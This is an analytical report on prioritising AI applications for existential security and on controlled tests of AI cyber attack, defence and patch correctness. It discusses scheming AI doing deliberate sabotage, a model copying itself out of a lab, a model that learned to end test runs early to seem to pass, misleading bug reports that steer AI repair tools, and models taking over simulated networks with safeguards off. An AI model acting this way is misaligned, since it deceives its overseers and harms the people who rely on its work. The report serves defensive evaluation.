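*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, sorts the most promising AI applications into three types. *Epistemic* applications, such as forecasting and fact-checking, help people see what is coming and judge it well. *Coordination-enabling* applications help people reach agreements and keep them. *Risk-targeted* applications each deal with a particular danger. Information security is risk-targeted, as are automated safety research and systems that watch for dangerous germs.

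Forethought doesn't rank the groups, but it gives two reasons for including security. Better security would limit the spread of powerful models, which could make it easier for developers to agree not to race, and it would make it harder for a model to copy itself out of a laboratory. People already know about stolen weights and unpatched software, and can start on both without a better forecast. This is a reply to the argument that forecasting should come first because people have to identify a danger before they can deal with it.

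Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) puts extreme security third among Magma's early preparations, after raising awareness of the risks and preparing to get safety research from AI.

Clymer's list mostly covers what Magma should prepare, so it doesn't directly rank jobs for an AI. In his plan, the AI's main job is the safety research that Magma is preparing for. Still, the order of his list makes sense for security too. RAND expected laboratories to need help from national security agencies to keep out the most capable states, and a government that doesn't believe in the danger is unlikely to offer that help.

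### What later work depends on

Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that alignment is "the foundation of everything else". Today's AI systems will help create later ones, so people need all of them to be honest and willing to take direction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, likewise calls automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety. He worries that AI will speed up work on AI capabilities while alignment research still moves at the pace of human researchers. Unless developers then slow down, they will probably soon have systems they can't control.

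Security has a similar claim, because theft or tampering could undo what the alignment researchers achieve. But a laboratory can protect its weights perfectly and still have a deceptive model, so neither job can wait until the other is finished. Partial success at either one helps with the other. Each month without a theft gives researchers another month of their lead to work on alignment, and a more honest model is more reliable for security work.

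Forecasting and negotiation could help both alignment and security. A treaty that slowed development would give people more time to work on both, though it would be worth less if a country outside it could steal the most capable model. The other work depends less on pandemic defence. A laboratory can study deception in AI models without a national stockpile of masks, so the case for putting pandemic defence first rests on how many people a pandemic could kill.

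### How far people have to trust the AI

None of these jobs is safe to give a scheming AI. Cotra points out that a misaligned AI might want to keep the option of threatening people with a biological weapon, and so have a reason to do poor work on pandemic defence. It would also have a reason to spoil tools that help people think clearly, because clearer thinkers might notice that it was misaligned. Carlsmith calls this *differential sabotage*, where the AI does badly on tasks that would help people control it and works properly on others.

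The damage would differ from job to job. A flaw planted in one program exposes the people who use it. Sabotaged alignment research could affect every later model, and a misleading forecast could change a government's decision without leaving faulty code to find. Pandemic defence has a further danger, since an AI that knows how to stop a virus from spreading may also know how to make it spread faster.

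Treaty verification requires parties who distrust each other to trust the verifier. Forethought suggests that AI could act as an arms inspector that doesn't leak secrets. But a Chinese official would have little reason to trust an American company's model to check whether America was keeping its promises, even if the model had done well in American tests. Forethought also warns that some coordination tools could help a small group seize power, and that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others with believable threats.

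Some security tasks require more trust in the AI than others. Accepting a bug report with a working demonstration requires very little, but giving an AI administrator access to a laboratory's whole network requires about as much as letting an AI design the next model's training. Checking everything either of those AIs does slows the work down, but people who stop checking may give the AI the power to take over.

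### How well people can check the results

In each field, people can test some results soon and have to use judgement for others.

| Job | What people can test | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing shared software | Whether a reported flaw is real and the patch stops the attack | Whether other dangerous flaws remain |
| Alignment research | Whether a model does better on known failures | Whether a more capable model will stay honest |
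| Forecasting | Whether about 70 of 100 events given a 70 per cent chance happen | Whether that record carries over to events without precedent |
| Treaty verification | Whether the AI finds violations that testers have staged | Whether it would report a real one |
| Pandemic detection | Whether it detects known germs in prepared samples | Whether it would notice a new one in time |

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute explain why the right-hand column causes so much trouble for alignment. They call a task *crisp* if people can verify success and experts agree on the answer, and *fuzzy* if it lacks clear criteria. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies about a more capable model is fuzzy, and people are often bad at it.

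Combining the evidence is also imprecise. Suppose a laboratory runs three tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. All three will miss it 0.1 per cent of the time if their misses are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they all miss the same models. The laboratory could therefore be wrong about its overall risk by a factor of 100 even if every test report is accurate.

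Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI isn't scheming, so this problem remains even without any intent to deceive. Training may make it worse, because if developers reward research that people approve of, the errors that survive tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. In many sciences, later experiments would expose such errors, but a laboratory that wrongly concludes its model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

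Some alignment research is much easier to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to train ten known faults out of small models. The faults included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and saw the trained models' scores on several public tests, but never the test questions. A separate AI monitor read their code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by copying a stronger model's behaviour.

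The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a test that the agents didn't know about and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the best AI method did better on all seven. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each AI score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

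So alignment research also includes plenty of work that people can check, as long as they know which fault they want to remove. They still have to decide whether the tests cover the faults that matter. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith's follow-up essay, objects more broadly that people can measure AI's capabilities by the money it earns, but can assess alignment only through "potentially faulty human judgement".

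The same complaint applies to the hardest part of security. A laboratory judging whether it is safe from a determined state also has to combine evidence from tests that may share a blind spot, and it gets little feedback because a skilled intruder can go unnoticed for years. Security has the advantage of a great many well-defined tasks, and completing one is useful even if the overall judgement is wrong.

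### How much would be done anyway

In an online exchange in 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said cybersecurity was unusual in that defenders might plausibly win even against much more capable attackers, though they weren't winning yet. He expected other targets to be harder to protect, but thought this kind of defence could at least delay trouble.

Christiano still thought alignment was more neglected. He estimated that cybersecurity received 100 to 1,000 times as much investment, although the expected harm from its shortcomings was perhaps a tenth as large. On those figures, cybersecurity received 1,000 to 10,000 times as much investment per unit of expected harm. He allowed that other reasonable estimates of the harm might differ from his by a factor of 10 to 100. Even if the harm from cybersecurity failures were 100 times his estimate, and so ten times the harm from alignment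 failures, cybersecurity would still receive 10 to 100 times as much per unit of harm.

These are rough guesses from 2022, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the conclusion. A better reply is that "cybersecurity" is too broad a category. A bank's spending on fraud detection does nothing to stop a foreign state from stealing model weights. Suppose the world spends $200 million a year on alignment and $100 billion on cybersecurity. If 0.1 per cent of the cybersecurity spending goes towards protecting model weights from states, that work gets $100 million, half as much as alignment.

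An AI company has a commercial reason to protect its weights, but it doesn't bear all the harm if a state steals them, so it will probably spend less on protection than the public would want. Brundage made a similar point about repairs to open-source libraries. Christiano's argument is therefore a strong objection to using scarce AI on security that companies already buy, but a much weaker one to using it on laboratories' defences against states or on shared code.

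The other candidates also differ in how much work they would attract without a special effort. Investors will pay for good forecasts, but few customers want to buy AI that checks compliance with treaties. Cotra notes that society spends only a small share of its income on pandemic defence and cyberdefence, and expects companies to be tempted to use AI for whatever people most want to pay for.

Forethought thinks extra effort might speed up the most obviously profitable applications by only weeks or months, and less profitable ones by many months or even years. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* adds that market forces might swamp such a gain, though it could still be worth having at a crucial time. A patching tool is far more useful if it arrives a month before attackers get an equally good tool for finding flaws than if it arrives a month after.

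### What "first" can reasonably mean

A laboratory with plenty of AI labour can do several jobs at once. Cotra imagines a company whose AI systems can do the work of 100,000 very capable people, but which assigns the equivalent of only 100 to safety. If it assigned 10,000 and split them evenly between security and alignment, each job would get 5,000, or 50 times the original total for safety. The share of AI labour that goes to protective work can therefore matter much more than which protective job comes first.

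Cotra thinks the companies' safety plans are most likely to fail because the companies won't move enough labour away from making AI more capable. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, writes that none of them has committed to moving a particular fraction of it. Such a commitment would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to decide what counts as safety work. Including security would make enforcement harder still, since a company could count the ordinary protection of its products towards its promised share.

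More AI labour will speed up some jobs more than others. Repairing code and running alignment experiments both need chips, but different people review the results, so the two can happen at the same time. Factories still need time to make protective equipment, and American and Chinese officials would still have to meet and agree on a treaty. Cotra concludes that people should start early on work with long lead times, such as stockpiling masks and vaccines, because AI may not be much help with it when the danger arrives. Pandemic defence may therefore be a job that people should start first, before AI is ready.

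Security may also come first because AI becomes good at it sooner than at other work. Cotra expects AI to be best at work that resembles programming and machine-learning research, and worse at negotiation, policy and moral philosophy. Carlsmith is less sure of the order, and suggests that helping people coordinate might require less capable AI than alignment research.

"First" is most defensible if it means that certain security work must come before certain other steps. A laboratory should protect a model from tampering before letting it write most of the laboratory's code, and from theft before the model can do AI research with little human help. Newman similarly advises using a new model for repairs before releasing it. Alignment research can continue throughout, and may well deserve a larger share of the AI labour than security.

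## Controlled tests of AI in attack and defence

The advantage defenders gain from using a new model before its release depends on how well AI finds and repairs flaws, how well it attacks, and how soon attackers get equally good AI. Researchers have measured each of these in controlled tests, but seldom two in the same test.

### Planted flaws in real programs

The American defence research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven of the original 42 teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, including Wireshark, which displays network traffic. They wrote most of the flaws for the contest, basing them on old ones, so that the models couldn't just reproduce answers from their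 training. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, and three times as many for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working.

The seven systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). A flaw counts as found if any one system found it. The figures that first circulated were 77 per cent found and 61 per cent patched, based on a count of 70 planted flaws. An editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects that count to 63. One line of DARPA's account gives the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws found, but 43 of 54 is 80 per cent. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research went into one of the systems, still gives the old 77 per cent, though it too describes this as a collective result.

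Anyone running just one of the systems would have done worse than someone running several. Zhang, Park and colleagues found in *SoK* (2026) that even the winning system, Team Atlanta's, failed on every task involving one Java library, where other systems found flaws.

The systems searched 54 million lines of code and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Teams spent about $152 per task. DARPA compares this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. This comparison makes the systems look slightly cheaper than they are, because companies pay only for genuine flaws, whereas the $152 is an average over all tasks. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12.

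Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues tried *fuzzing*, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and waits for it to crash. Without a language model, it found 34 of the 63. The seven systems found 22 of the other 29, including 15 in tasks that showed the system a recent change to the code. Language models helped most when the harmful input had to follow complicated rules, as a PDF file does, or when they had a hint about where to look. An attacker who reads a newly published patch has a similar hint.

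Crashes explain most of the gap between the teams' scores. Team Atlanta finished with 392.8 points and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, with 219.4. Trail of Bits and another team stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark's compiled files took up about a terabyte and filled their disks. A third team's system ran out of memory after submitting more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw. Better engineering would fix these failures, but for now they hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker who can't get a program to build can try a different one, but Wireshark's users still need someone to check it.

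No one attacked anything in the final, so it can't show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Finding a flaw is the first step for both, and DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open-source, which would make them available to attackers too. Only the patching was purely defensive, and it didn't protect anyone by itself. The final didn't require maintainers to accept the patches or organisations such as hospitals to install them, and some patches stopped a crash without correctly repairing the flaw.

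### Attack and defence at once

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between teams of AI agents, run partly to test earlier claims that AI favours attackers. The matches took place on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical Linux machines with flaws in them. On each team, one agent defended the team's machine with full administrator access, while another attacked the opponent's machine, knowing only its network address. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

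| What counts as success | Teams that managed it, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patching at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patching, and keeping all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patching, keeping services running and keeping the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

The 54.3 per cent is the share of teams that patched something, not the share of flaws patched. Balassone and colleagues couldn't calculate the share of flaws because the platform doesn't publish how many its machines have. If attack and defence were equally likely to succeed, a gap as wide as 25 to 13 would arise only about 2 per cent of the time. The attackers did slightly better under either of the stricter definitions of defence, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

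The two sides may still have been unequal. With only 46 results, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the strictest comparison runs from a lead of about 4 percentage points for the defenders to a lead of about 30 for the attackers. Even the defenders' early lead is less certain than it looks, because the calculation treats the two teams in a match as separate evidence, although they had the same machine and the same model. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams patched a flaw or neither did.

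The strictest definition of a successful defence is also rather demanding. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven of those count as successful defences, because the team also had to patch a flaw and keep its services running throughout. In the other 26 cases, a hospital would still have benefited from avoiding a break-in, though a later attack might succeed.

Defending agents often lost points by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and people had to steer them back to the task. People also had to help attacking agents that struggled with a standard hacking tool. The time limit probably held attackers back more than defenders. Only one attacking agent gained full control of a machine in the time allowed, and a real intruder can take weeks. But a real defender rarely starts work at the same moment as the attacker, on a single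 machine that nobody is using.

Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for Alias Robotics, which builds the agents they tested, and they end their paper by urging defenders to adopt these agents. They also report the stricter results, which count against that advice. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) later cites the contests as evidence that "agentic defenders out-patch attackers" but omits the stricter results. The platform closed the contests in June 2025, so nobody can rerun them there with a newer model.

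### Simulated company networks

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI can carry out a long attack from beginning to end. Its simulated company network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the break-in.

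AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete takeover of the network The Last Ones, in April 2026. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had taken over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Anthropic hadn't released a new model between the two Mythos Preview tests, so a developer's later work on an existing model can make it much better at attacking.

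The Last Ones has no security staff and does not penalise models for setting off alarms. This matters because AI attacks in early 2026 were noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose warning about such attacks is cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

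AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The network keeps ordinary, management and research systems apart, signs or encrypts internal traffic, and runs protective software on its machines. AISI had planted a route for attackers through The Last Ones but not through Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through.

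AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the simulation in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding one run lost to an unrelated fault. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

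Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. The computers lacked the latest patches, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to hack their way to. Protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to the attack.

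Other omissions made the test harder for the models. Zero Energy has no forgotten machines, equipment too old to patch or employees who put off updates, all of which would give an attacker more ways in. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, but that the result isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

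GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took more than five hours. Such a team would at least have had time to act, provided that the attack set off an alert and someone was on duty.

The router mistake also suggests that defenders could use these models to find flaws that experts miss. SpecterOps helped build the network and the NCSC helped review its design, yet the models found an unintended way in. A company could pay a few hundred dollars to have a model attack a copy of its network, then close any route the model found. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network in the next version.

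### How long a head start lasts

Attackers can't easily use the most capable closed models with the safeguards off, as AISI did, but they can use open-weight models that way as soon as those are capable enough. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

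AISI got this range by matching each open model to the closed model it most resembled and comparing their release dates. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. GLM-5.2 got only about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has so few simulated networks.

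The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse on the network than GLM-5.2, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

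Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, soon did better. Moonshot released it to users in July 2026 and promised to publish the weights later that month. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But it reached step 17 on average, close to the 16 steps of the five-month-old Opus 4.6, while the leading closed models averaged 28.5.

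Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. It was tested on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites, and never managed to run code of its own choosing. The most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the 41. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore places it significantly below the newest closed models. AISI had also warned that its estimate of four to seven months didn't show how soon open models would match the large improvements of spring 2026. The estimate is even less useful to defenders for predicting when an open model might get through Zero Energy.

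Four to seven months is therefore a rough limit on the head start, and many defenders will get less. The gap starts when a developer releases a closed model, but a hospital's head start begins only when the hospital, or someone repairing its software, gets access. An attacker who steals the closed model's weights or gets past its safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open one. The developer has the longest head start because it can use its model before releasing it.

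Owners also have to install the fixes in that time. Brundage puts the average patch lag for American hospital equipment at 491 days, more than twice as long as even a seven-month gap.

### Whether attackers gain as much as defenders

None of these tests tried both an older and a newer model on attack and defence, so they can't show which side was improving faster. The contests come closest, but they used one model in 2025, so they show only how the two sides compared at that time.

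Improvement has been measured separately for attack and defence. For attack, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task a model could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded that trend. On Zero Energy, none of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs succeeded, while all of GPT-6 Astra's completed runs did.

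For defence, the entrants in DARPA's challenge found 37 per cent of the planted flaws in the 2024 semi-final and 86 per cent in the final a year later. The share they patched rose from 25 to 68 per cent. But some of this improvement came from a rule change. In the semi-final, a system could score for a patch only if it had also demonstrated the flaw, which held back systems that were better at patching flaws than finding them. The organisers dropped that requirement for the final.

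Attackers and defenders probably gain about equally from AI that finds flaws, since both can use it on the same code. Once the flaws are found, the tests show AI doing more of the attacker's job than the defender's. On AISI's networks, models with some initial access carried out the rest of the attack by themselves, though they didn't have to avoid a security team. In DARPA's final, AI wrote patches, but people would still have had to review, release and install them. The equal-gain objection is therefore strongest for software that many separate owners have to update, and weaker for a laboratory, which can attack its own network with its newest model and make the repairs itself.

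A capable security team, especially one with its own AI, might change the result on Zero Energy. AISI wrote in May that it planned to add active defences to its tests, but by December it had added only the protective software on Zero Energy.

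## Controlled tests of whether AI-written patches are correct

In DARPA's final, some patches stopped a crash without repairing the flaw behind it. Several research groups have since measured how often that happens by applying stricter checks to AI-written patches that had passed the usual test, which checks that the original proof of concept no longer works.

### Stopping the crash but not the cause

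*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of security tasks built from real programs. In each of its 300 repair tasks, an AI agent gets a faulty program, a crash report and a proof of concept. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 per cent of these repair tasks.

Part of that score may come from memory, since the flaws are old and public and the models may have seen the developers' fixes in training. On average, a quarter of the patches from three agents closely matched those fixes, compared with 11 per cent when the models worked alone from a short extract of the code.

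An agent can also pass by stopping the crash where it appears. Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. Mruby hands up to 14 values to a function one by one, but bundles 15 or more into a list. A compiler bug left 15 values unbundled in one rare case. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated the first value as a list and read memory it shouldn't have.

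The developers corrected the compiler. The AI's patch instead checked, at the point of the crash, that the first value was a list. The proof of concept stopped working, but other functions that read their values the same way could still crash. If the first value happened to be a list, mruby carried on with the wrong data and gave no error.

Codex changed a function named in the crash report in 81 per cent of its patches. It did so 64 per cent of the time even in the 92 tasks where the developers had made their repair elsewhere.

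### Five checks on the same patches

Shen and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, PatchBench, with 213 tasks in which the cause of the crash always lies outside the functions named in the crash report. They moved each old flaw into a newer version of its program and altered the code around it so that a memorised fix would no longer work. The share of patches that were near-copies of the developers' fixes fell to between 0 and 1.4 per cent.

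They also wrote a correct patch for each task. To test the agents' patches, they used fuzzing to produce more attack inputs that trigger the same flaw, typically a few dozen per task, along with many harmless inputs. A good patch had to block every attack input and give the same output as the correct patch on the harmless ones. The table shows how Codex's patches did on these checks, with counts calculated from the percentages Shen and colleagues report.

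| Check | Patches that pass | Lost at this check | Share of the 213 tasks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original proof of concept no longer works | 207 | 6 of 213 (3%) | 97% |
| Similar attacks no longer work either | 174 | 33 of 207 (16%) | 82% |
| The project's own tests pass, and harmless inputs cause no memory errors | 144 | 30 of 174 (17%) | 68% |
| The output on harmless inputs matches that of the correct patch | 126 | 18 of 144 (13%) | 59% |
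| A person reading the patch finds the cause fully repaired | 117 | 9 of 126 (7%) | 55% |

Codex did best of the 11 agents. On average, the agents stopped the original proof of concept in 83.1 per cent of tasks but passed all the automatic checks in only 45.3 per cent. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 a task increased Codex's score only slightly, from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent. All the agents failed on the same 67 tasks.

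Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the proof of concept but failed a later check, 41 had only added a check to the code near the crash, as in mruby. Other agents' patches did more damage. Buttercup, the system Trail of Bits entered in DARPA's contest, stopped an attack on one flaw in a network-monitoring library by deleting the code that extracted details from encrypted connections, which also removed that feature.

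Patches changed what a program does more often than they added a new memory error. About 20 per cent of Codex's patches failed the comparison of outputs, while about 2 per cent failed the check for new memory errors on harmless inputs. Other kinds of new vulnerability are harder to detect automatically. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) reports 135 of them, confirmed by hand, in fixes to ordinary bugs by Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model. Developers who fixed the same bugs introduced 12. On a smaller set of bugs, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and the developers two, so the large gap may be limited to older models.

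PatchBench probably understates how well agents would do on a typical flaw, because it contains only the kind that is hardest for them. That kind made up less than a third of SEC-bench. But the choice of flaws doesn't fully explain the poor results. In Zhang and colleagues' study of DARPA's contest, which Shen and colleagues cite, 16 to 38 per cent of the patches by Team Atlanta's system and Anthropic's Claude Code were incorrect, even though they could pass every automatic check.

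### Attacking the patched program

In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent attack another's patches. The attacking agent turns a description of a known flaw into a proof-of-concept attack, the repairing agent writes a patch, and the attacking agent then looks for a way round it. The next patch must stop every attack that worked. Ordinary software runs the attacks, so neither agent decides whether it has succeeded.

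In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already stopped the original proof of concept. Iranmanesh and colleagues treat 41 per cent as an upper limit, because some of the new attacks may have been the original in another form. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A more capable model might write better patches, but it might also find more ways round them.

The attacking agent kept finding new attacks in later rounds. It succeeded in 37 per cent of the runs that reached the second round and 53 per cent of those that reached the third. Only eight runs reached the fourth and final round, and the agent succeeded in four of them (50 per cent).

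Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the finished patches against 324 attacks that the agents had never seen and that the developers' own fixes stop. Patches written in a single pass stopped 78.1 per cent of them, averaged over the 101 flaws. Patches that had been through the rounds of attack stopped 84.7 per cent, but cost $2.09 per flaw instead of $0.45. The extra rounds made no difference for most flaws, improved the results for 17 and worsened them for three.

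Human developers leave gaps too. For 40 of the 101 flaws, Iranmanesh and colleagues found at least one attack that still worked after the official fix. One of these flaws was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could make it write files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's full path began with the path of that folder. But if the folder was called "target", a file in a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" also passed, because its path began with the same characters. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later.

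The AI patches stopped 62.5 per cent of these leftover attacks after the rounds of attack, and 42.1 per cent without them. This doesn't make them better overall than the developers' official fixes, which by definition stop none of the leftover attacks but stop all of the other 324. Still, a maintainer who rejects every imperfect AI patch may be holding AI patches to a standard that many human patches don't meet.

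### Tests that reject good patches

A low score can also mean that the tests are bad. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of ordinary programming problems. OpenAI found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. It had chosen problems that models often failed, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower. OpenAI also judged about 30 per cent of the public tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, to be broken.

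Tests can also accept incorrect patches. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites research finding that 31 per cent of the patches that passed the original SWE-bench did so because the tests were weak.

Security benchmarks have had similar trouble. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), which draws on 1,000 real vulnerabilities, the best agent repaired 23.0 per cent. A revised version, *PatchEval-Verified*, aims to accept any valid repair, even one unlike the official patch, and to test more thoroughly whether the flaw is still exploitable. Two of the systems listed repaired 62.6 and 66.1 per cent of its 230 cases. Better models and fairer tests may both have raised the scores, but we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed.

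Shen and colleagues guarded against rejecting correct patches by comparing a program's final output. Meta's AutoPatchBench instead compares values inside individual functions, which can count against a correct patch that reaches the right answer by another route. Shen and colleagues also read all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and found that none of them fixed the vulnerability. The low scores they reported are therefore unlikely to come mainly from unfair tests.

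### Malicious patches and AI reviewers

All of these studies assume that the AI is trying to do the job. On deliberate harm, Happe and colleagues warn that automated defences detect only around 62 per cent of attempts to slip vulnerabilities into a project through its patches. The figure comes from *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2025), where it measures something slightly different.

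Przymus and colleagues wrote 51 misleading bug reports to test whether they could trick an AI repair tool into harming a project. In 46 cases, the tool's patch did what the attacker wanted. Several AI filters read the reports beforehand and together flagged 32 of the 51. The 62 per cent detection rate is therefore for malicious reports, not malicious patches.

The study separately measured how often the patches were detected. GitHub Copilot, acting as an AI reviewer, raised a security concern about 30 of the 51 patches (59 per cent). The projects' own tests failed on 12, and CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known vulnerability patterns, flagged none.

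These totals include 13 reports that were meant only to waste the defenders' time. The other 38 aimed to make the program or its testing system unsafe. According to the study, Copilot raised a concern about 28 of the resulting patches (74 per cent), while 11 (29 per cent) failed the tests. The AI reviewer was much better than ordinary tests at detecting sabotage, but it missed about a quarter of the dangerous patches. A person also had to read its comments and decide whether to reject the patch.

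The tools date from 2025, and newer reviewers may do better. But the AI that wrote these patches was not trying to hide anything, so 74 per cent is probably too optimistic for sabotage by a scheming model. Two experienced people who studied the bug reports found them plausible at first glance, but thought a human could have stopped most of them after a closer look. That closer look is expensive compared with the attack, since a malicious report cost about 0.03 cents to write. The repair tool spent an average of 87 cents acting on each one.

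The attacking agent in the study by Iranmanesh and colleagues is also a kind of AI reviewer. Its objections are easier to trust than Copilot's because software can confirm them. But it searches only for new ways to exploit the reported flaw, so it would miss an unrelated flaw planted in the same patch.

People who rely on a test of an AI-written patch also have to control the test. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports that an AI system patched 23 flaws and all the patches passed a before-and-after test. For each flaw, the proof of concept worked on the original program, failed on the patched one, and worked again once the patch was removed. But the results came from the AI worker's own record, and nobody ran the tests again. *Helpful or Harmful?* mentions a model that learned during training to end a test run early, so that it appeared to pass although no tests had run.

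### What a passed check is worth

If every patch that failed a check really was wrong, about 55 per cent of Codex's patches on PatchBench (117 of 213) were fully correct. Among the patches that stopped the original proof of concept, the share was about 57 per cent. A maintainer who ran only that test would have learned almost nothing about whether a patch was correct, because nearly all of Codex's patches passed it, including the incorrect ones.

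The same test, whether a patch stops the proof of concept, is more informative for a weaker agent. RoboDuck, another system from DARPA's contest, passed all the automatic checks in 30 per cent of tasks overall, but in 64 per cent of the tasks where its patch stopped the proof of concept. As agents improve, the test becomes less useful for telling their good patches from bad ones.

The share of correct patches rises to 67 per cent among Codex patches that also stopped the similar attacks, and to 81 per cent among those that also passed the project's own tests and the search for new memory errors. A maintainer facing a new flaw could automate about this much checking, but 19 of every 100 patches accepted would still be wrong. Some of those would block most attacks and be better than nothing, while others would break a feature that users need.

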